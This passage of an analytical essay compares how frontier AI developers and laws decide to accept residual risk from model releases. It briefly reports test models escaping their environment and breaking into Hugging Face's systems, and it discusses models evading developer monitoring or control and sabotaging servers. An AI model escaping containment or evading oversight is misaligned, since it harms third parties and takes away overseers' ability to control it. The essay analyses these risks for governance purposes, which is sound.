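At Microsoft, staff prepare a recommendation arguing, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. The executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. This at least gives the decision to people whose job includes governance, although they still work for a company that sells the model.

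Meta left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Amazon's senior leadership had to approve the safeguards on a model with critical capabilities before deployment. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" to reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but it didn't identify an officer who would accept the remaining risk.

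| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Does the decider also answer for revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee; board | Yes, if it is the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, under its ordinary powers | Chief executive, yes; officer, not specified |
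| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Parent company's board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified |
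| Amazon (2025) | Staff who develop and test the model | Senior leadership | Board, under its ordinary powers | Yes, as a group |
| xAI (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified |

"Ordinary powers" means that directors can overrule managers, as they can at almost any company. But they may not hear about a release in time to overrule it, and they normally have a duty to shareholders. This check is weaker still at Meta because the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes.

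### Should the person who gains from a release accept its risk?

A chief executive who accepts residual risk does so mostly on behalf of strangers. Suppose that delaying a model by two months would cost its developer $200 million in sales, and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 (the figures are invented). The delay would save society $500 million on average, well over its cost. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can't lose more than that. The delay would save them only $50 million on average, so a chief executive who thought only of the shareholders would release the model now.

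Even a chief executive who sincerely wants to protect the public hears about lost sales every day and may never see the disaster, and can easily find a risk acceptable when the company needs it to be. Vague standards make this worse, because the more a decision depends on judgment, the more it matters what the person making it stands to gain. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

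One reply is that a single decision-maker is accountable. If a release goes badly, everyone knows who approved it, whereas the members of a large committee can blame each other. The chief executive also controls the money, and so can pay for safeguards that a safety officer without a budget could only demand. Appendix B makes leadership responsible for resourcing safeguards as well as for accepting the remaining risk. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin, reporting on OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

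Accountability is a good reason to involve the chief executive, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. It works when others can find out what the decision-maker knew and impose a penalty that matters. Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a release, and no penalty would make up for thousands of deaths.

The need for speed is another argument for a single decision-maker, but it justifies letting one person stop a model, not release one. If a universal jailbreak is spreading online, someone has to be able to restrict the model within the hour, and OpenAI's framework has a fast track for such emergencies. Launches can also be urgent, for example when defenders need a model to find software flaws before attackers do, but getting a second person's approval shouldn't take long. A company could let any of several people halt a release and require all of them to approve it.

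The board can step in, and OpenAI's committee has shown that it will, but the committee can act only on what it knows, and not every risky decision is a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber testing three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

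In effect, staff accepted the risk of carrying on. Appendix B gives the chief executive all final decisions under the framework, but that authority has little effect if the people running a test don't recognise that they have a decision to refer to someone more senior. A better rule would specify which warning signs require staff to stop and ask, and whom they must ask.

For releases, the simplest improvement would be to require approval from someone who isn't responsible for revenue and whom the chief executive can't dismiss. On paper, OpenAI's committee comes closest to this. It would come closer if it had its own technical staff and more members who, like Kolter, don't sit on the corporation's board.

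### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The person who accepts the risk relies on staff to work out what a model can do. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would replace its departing head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. That executive could bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but would also have to balance research progress against safety before a question reached the chief executive.

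A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, wrote that the team had assessed potential catastrophic risks from the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job in the reorganization.

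OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. As of that update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

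Both sides say that senior people lead the work on each subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin was concerned that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI said that they have the same boss, but not whether they share staff or whether anyone below Jain combines their findings.

That concern is reasonable, because the dangers interact. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. Specialists who each study one subject could miss this. SAG has members from across the company and reviews every kind of risk the framework tracks, so it might catch what the specialists miss, but only if the reports it receives describe how the risks interact.

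Appendix B doesn't mention a preparedness team, so even if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI didn't change who may accept the risk. But it may have changed how much that person knows when accepting the risk. OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by naming who now compiles the reports on capabilities and safeguards for SAG, and who checks them for risks that span more than one subject.

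## May a developer accept more risk because its competitors do?

Whoever approves a release also has to choose what to compare its risk with. Suppose one company already offers a model that will help almost anyone grow a dangerous virus, and a competitor is about to release an equally capable model whose filters stop most such requests. Judged alone, the second model might carry more residual risk than its developer would normally accept. But a terrorist could already use the first model, so releasing the second may barely raise the chance of an attack. This is called marginal-risk reasoning, and some developers have written it into their safety frameworks.

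*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise argues that a model whose weights anyone can download adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists, so a developer that claims a low marginal risk may be guessing. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. People can train an open model further and weaken its protections, as the paper notes in discussing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

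### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI argues that this could raise the risk for the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's weak biology safeguards wouldn't justify reducing OpenAI's protection against cyberattacks.

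OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. If the model is public, OpenAI could run its own capability tests and try some jailbreaks. The clause also covers models that a rival uses only in-house, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could confirm much about those.

OpenAI must then assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition matters most because it concerns the effect on the world rather than fairness between companies. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and "meaningfully" is about as vague as "sufficiently".

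OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, which would let outsiders object. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. If the other developer's filters missed 40% of harmful requests and OpenAI's missed 2%, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they missed 39% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the other developer improves.

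Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decision when it doesn't invoke the clause. In ordinary safeguard determinations, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The three conditions don't apply to these determinations. SAG could find modest safeguards sufficient partly because rivals' safeguards are no better, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major deployments, but readers might not be able to tell how much the comparison with rivals influenced the decision.

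OpenAI's lower biology threshold has a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so a rival's release can't bring OpenAI's model back under the threshold. The release can only change which safeguards OpenAI thinks the model needs.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic used to have an escape clause of its own. Williams and Freund recount that the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The February 2026 rewrite replaced strong default commitments with more modest ones, which Anthropic strengthens if other developers are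 careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic sets out these promises in Appendix A of the current policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those over its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models too, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of those competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

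Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything. This promise isn't limited to highly capable models.

Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The pressure to cut corners would also be greatest then. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it has promised to keep its present protections against basic biological and chemical weapons whatever others do.

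Anthropic admits that it often won't know which scenario it is in, which could be a serious weakness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the danger is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

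Anthropic can also rely on marginal risk when explaining a decision. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies proceeding partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures are more extensive than the acknowledgement OpenAI requires, but Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

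Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. If a rival would fix a broken filter after a private warning, the risk from that filter is avoidable, so Anthropic shouldn't count it as part of the background risk.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Other developers make similar comparisons less formally. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models and security. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

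Meta's 2025 framework reserved its most serious category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, which excludes a model that only repeats what another already offers. Microsoft's 2025 framework considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. A company that builds a comparison with what is already available into its threshold or risk assessment does not have to announce an exception to take it into account.

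*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could gradually weaken standards across the industry. It recommends that each company state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, so that outsiders can see if it lowers that standard.

### How acceptable increments add up

Suppose five developers all consider a 1% annual chance of an AI-assisted attack killing thousands of people intolerable. Each considers a release acceptable if it adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the existing risk. The numbers are made up, and for simplicity the risk starts at zero and the increments add together.

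| Release | Risk the developer treats as given | Risk it adds | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0% | 0.3 points | 0.3% |
| Second developer | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 0.6% |
| Third developer | 0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.9% |
| Fourth developer | 0.9% | 0.3 points | 1.2% |
| Fifth developer | 1.2% | 0.3 points | 1.5% |

The fourth release takes the total risk past the level that all five developers considered intolerable, even though each followed its own rule and calculated correctly. If each developer adds another 0.3 percentage points with a new model the following year, the total reaches 3%. Each firm's baseline consists of the others' releases, so every release that a firm justifies by its baseline raises the baseline for the others.

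Measuring every release against a world without AI wouldn't be enough, because each developer would still find that its first model added only 0.3 points. The developers would need to limit the total added risk and divide it among themselves, for example at 0.2 points each. No company has the authority to impose that on the others, and a sixth company could enter the market at any time.

The increments might not add together. If every attacker needs only one model and the models are equally useful, a second model without safeguards may add almost no risk. But the reasoning then fails in another way. Suppose two such models are on the market and together account for a 1% annual risk. If only one company added effective safeguards, attackers would move to the other model and the risk would stay at 1%. Both companies can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, even though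 the whole 1% would disappear if both added safeguards. Marginal risk measures what one company can change alone, so it is a poor measure of what the companies are jointly responsible for.

### Does restraint by one developer help?

A safeguard that attackers can easily avoid still hinders legitimate users. If a filter sends a terrorist to a rival's model but also blocks a vaccine researcher's question, the researcher loses an answer and the public gains very little protection. This is the best argument for a clause like OpenAI's, and it is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

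Restraint can also be expensive for the company. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some training for two weeks. The same week, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported Anthropic's position that it didn't need to slow down. So a pause at one leading developer didn't immediately lead to a pause at another. This is only weak evidence that restraint achieves nothing, because OpenAI was responding partly to its own security failure, and a rival could reasonably think the same reasons didn't apply to it.

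Anthropic may be right to fear that a careful developer would fall behind and lose its influence, but the argument is dangerous because a company could use it to defend almost any release. A company can nearly always think of some good it would do with more money and a better model. To justify a particular release, it would need to show that the influence it keeps is likely to prevent more harm than the release causes.

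The opposing worry is a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, so all of them take on more danger while their positions in the race stay about the same. When OpenAI published its clause, Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

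Marcus's remark overstates what the clause allows, since OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival it pointed to. If every developer adopted the same clause, none could use it to become less protective than the least careful company. But that company could still set the standard for everyone, because the others could lower their protections almost to its level if they judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

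The argument for these clauses is also much stronger for malicious users than for misaligned models. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another, but an AI agent that sabotages its developer's servers is no less dangerous because a second agent is doing the same at another company. If anything, the two risks add together. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a starting point for common safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This proposal addresses competitive pressure more directly than a clause about rivals can, but OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or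 what evidence would be enough to pass it.

### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund note that he defended it in a blog post. He had helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023, and he wrote that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators practices they could later require.

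Karnofsky thought the old policy had started to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection against theft by governments. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would halt the company.

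He also expected a pause by Anthropic alone to backfire. Policymakers would think the company alarmist, he argued, and some competitors close behind would see an opportunity. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances but doubted that he could define them in advance. He described the promises about competitors as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem.

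One critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic argued that if it had always depended on competitors, Anthropic should have said so clearly. Another objection was that a promise means little if leaders can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Williams and Freund partly agree. They say the escape clause did exist, in a footnote, but Anthropic let people believe that its commitment to pause was binding.

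Another critic pointed out that companies aren't careful or careless by nature. A careful company that matches the speed of a careless one may no longer be the developer whose influence was worth preserving. This is probably the most serious weakness in Anthropic's argument, although a company could keep up with a rival and still spend more on safeguards.

Critics also objected that Karnofsky treated political will as outside Anthropic's control, when its chief executive could help create it by calling for everyone to pause. Williams and Freund made a milder version of this point in early 2026, arguing that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. One commenter, however, welcomed the change and thought that commitments to pause unilaterally had turned out to be a bad approach.

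Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the new policy but came to support it. They concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also feared that leaving the promise in place and relying on the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That temptation remains under version 3 because a Risk Report can rest on the same argument, although the board and the Trust may then have to approve it. Their argument about honesty explains why Anthropic dropped a promise it didn't expect to keep, but not why it didn't replace the promise with a weaker limit.

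### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer is publicly known to have invoked a clause that lets it accept more risk because its competitors do. OpenAI would have to announce that it was adjusting its safeguards if it invoked its clause. In its best-known recent decision, in September 2026, it instead said that Astra, its first model at the Critical level, required stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

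Competitors' behaviour may still have affected ordinary release decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has to announce when a comparison with other models was the deciding factor.

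## What do laws and codes require of the decision?

A developer that compares itself with its competitors is still choosing its own standard. The law could instead set how much risk is acceptable, or give someone outside the company the final decision. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, and for a few months New York's statute included a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

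### The EU Code's acceptance rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. One way to do this is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must meet the same duties some other way. The independent experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

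The chapter's name for the decision is "systemic risk acceptance determination". The company first writes into its safety framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define a series of tiers for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It defines each tier mainly by measurable model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and justify its claim that using the tiers will keep the risk acceptable.

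The company must settle all this at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It can revise the framework later if it records how and why, so the Code doesn't stop it from changing a tier after seeing its test results. But it would have to show the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

When it applies its criteria, the company must leave a safety margin for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company starts a tier at a score of 60 on a test of virology skills, and better prompting has raised its past models' scores by up to 10 points after release (the figures are invented). It might then treat any model that scores 50 or more as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin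 but doesn't specify a size. Its glossary ties that word to best practice or better, so a company with a much thinner margin than its peers would have to justify it. Comparing companies wouldn't show that a margin was too thin if all of them had thin margins.

Under the Code, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds both each separate risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Anthropic's current policy has no general rule of this kind. The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless, although a company could try to write one into its own criteria.

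The company then has to defend the decision in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the size of the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding without delay.

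The Code doesn't specify who must make the decision, but it describes one arrangement that is presumed to be adequate. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risk. A different executive, who isn't responsible for research or products, monitors the work and carries out risk assessments. A head of product could therefore be responsible for managing the risk of a product launch, but someone without that conflict of interest would check the work. Companies may choose another arrangement if it allocates the responsibilities clearly.

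### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish them for a breach. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can order a model off the market, 高 (2026) reported in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

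These powers let the Office challenge a company's idea of acceptable risk. It could read a Model Report, decide that the safety margin was too small, run its own tests on the model and demand stronger safeguards. It would need to act quickly to prevent harm, because the model would usually be on sale already.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office's staffing is a concern. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the model evaluation unit at 36. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation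 of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office.

The Office also depends on companies for information. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act to passage, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

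### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to its legal obligations in the EU and California. Under the Code, the new document serves as the public summary of a fuller framework, so the AI Office may have details that the public doesn't.

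OpenAI decides whether to accept residual risk by considering the scale and probability of the harm, the tier the model has reached, and whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level of risk. If the risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize" it, a phrase that also appears in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The tiers are fairly concrete for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers help equivalent to public resources, or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the tiers describe abilities, and the public document doesn't specify how much residual risk OpenAI would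 accept at each tier or which safeguards each one requires.

The gap is larger for harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes none. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether one person reads it or a network of fake accounts sends it to millions. But without published tiers, outsiders can't tell at what point OpenAI would find the risk of manipulation too high.

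OpenAI gives only one example of its "appropriate safety margins", which is that it treats a model as over a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. This compensates for weak tests. The Code requires the margin to also cover the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards, but OpenAI gives no comparable example for that.

OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk is informed by recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", advice from outside experts. The public framework gives no examples of conditions under which that justification might lapse. A useful condition might be that it lapses if anyone finds a universal jailbreak that the company can't fix within a week. A condition like "if the risk increases materially" would be much less useful, because OpenAI would then have to decide what counted as material.

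OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for European purposes and reviews material changes to the framework. In the Code, oversight means supervising how a company assesses and reduces risk, which is separate from managing the risk. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it decides on deployments. Neither document explains whether the Irish directors could refuse a European release that the chief executive had approved. If they can't, the subsidiary has little control over a decision it must defend to the AI Office.

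The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people and cost $3 billion would exceed the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. It would fall far short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own evolving practices.

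The lower figure may not change many release decisions, because OpenAI's Tier 2 for biology describes the same ability as the lower biology threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the new document, OpenAI has to consider smaller disasters, but it looks for much the same warning signs in the model.

### California's SB 53

OpenAI's figures resemble those in California's law, except that the law also counts serious injuries. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of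 its developer or user.

The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

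The law doesn't require the safeguards to reach any particular standard. In their statement of intent, legislators wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they didn't make that a duty. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek a civil penalty against a developer that ignores its own framework. Under the Seoul commitments, such a developer risked only its reputation. The threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises to keep its filter's failure rate below 1% could break the law by reaching 2%, while one that promises "appropriate" filters would be much harder to prove in violation. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes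 the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exemption just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer, which limits the marginal-risk reasoning that developers use elsewhere.

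The first public dispute over OpenAI's compliance after it released Astra was about missing documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI could be in breach however safe the model is. A company could also comply by publishing every required summary while accepting a risk that most people would think far too high.

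The law also didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The definition of a reportable incident probably explains this. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI originally opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

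### New York's abandoned ban

New York's first approach was stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention.

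"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", but the developer wouldn't have had the final say on what it meant. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, or for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Judges already decide what is reasonable in lawsuits over badly maintained lifts or surgeons' mistakes. Doing so here would have been harder, because they would have had few past cases to go on and the developer would have held much of the evidence. A developer would also have struggled to predict before a release whether a court would agree with its judgment.

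Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and the requirement for an annual independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of New York's and California's rules, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk.

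New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including further reporting requirements. The amended act still bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model, but only if the developer hasn't filed a statement of its ownership and contact details or hasn't paid its share of the office's costs.

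### Does any law set the acceptable level?

None of these laws sets a level of acceptable risk. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion determine which disasters a developer must think about, but not how likely a disaster can be before the developer has to stop. Neither state's law specifies whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material", and neither would automatically forbid a release if it were.

| Rules | Who decides what is acceptable | Must the developer hold back a model that is too risky? | Maximum penalty |
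|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, but the AI Office can challenge it | Yes, if the risk fails the developer's own criteria | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, original RAISE Act | Ultimately a court | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
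| New York, amended RAISE Act | Developer | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Legislatures have reasonable grounds for leaving the details to developers. Tests and safeguards change within months, and a legislature that wrote a numerical limit into law in 2025 might well have chosen a poor measure. Published frameworks also let regulators compare companies and learn which methods work before requiring any of them.

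Developers can choose their methods without also choosing the acceptable level of risk. New York's original wording was a possible compromise, because it left the methods to the developer and let a court decide whether the result was reasonable. The European system now comes closest to this, since the AI Office can examine a company's reasons and overrule it. The Office would have to decide for itself how much risk is too much, because the Code doesn't define this.

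## How did OpenAI judge its safeguards for High biological capability?

No law sets a limit on acceptable risk, so OpenAI's releases are the best guide to how much risk it accepts. Its longest record is in biology. Since July 2025, it has treated a series of models as having High biological capability, meaning they might help a novice make a known biological weapon, and has released them after finding their safeguards sufficient.

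### What the Safety Advisory Group reviews

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) bases its review on the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's staff write. They explain which safeguards address which routes to severe harm, show how well the safeguards work, assess the residual risk and note the limits of their evidence. For example, they might disclose that red-teamers had tested an older version of a filter. SAG can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

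SAG then clears the safeguards, asks for more tests or finds them insufficient. Finding them insufficient amounts to advising OpenAI to wait until the problem is fixed, but none of the three outcomes is an outright recommendation to abandon a release. OpenAI wants SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The three claims that OpenAI can make about malicious users fail in different ways. The robustness claim fails once somebody finds a reliable jailbreak. The usage monitoring claim can still hold after that jailbreak if OpenAI catches the person before the harm grows too large. The trust-based access claim fails if a vetted customer turns out to be dishonest or loses control of an account.

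OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most releases need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. Reuse is sensible if the old evidence still applies to the new model, but it could carry a mistake in the first review into many later ones.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

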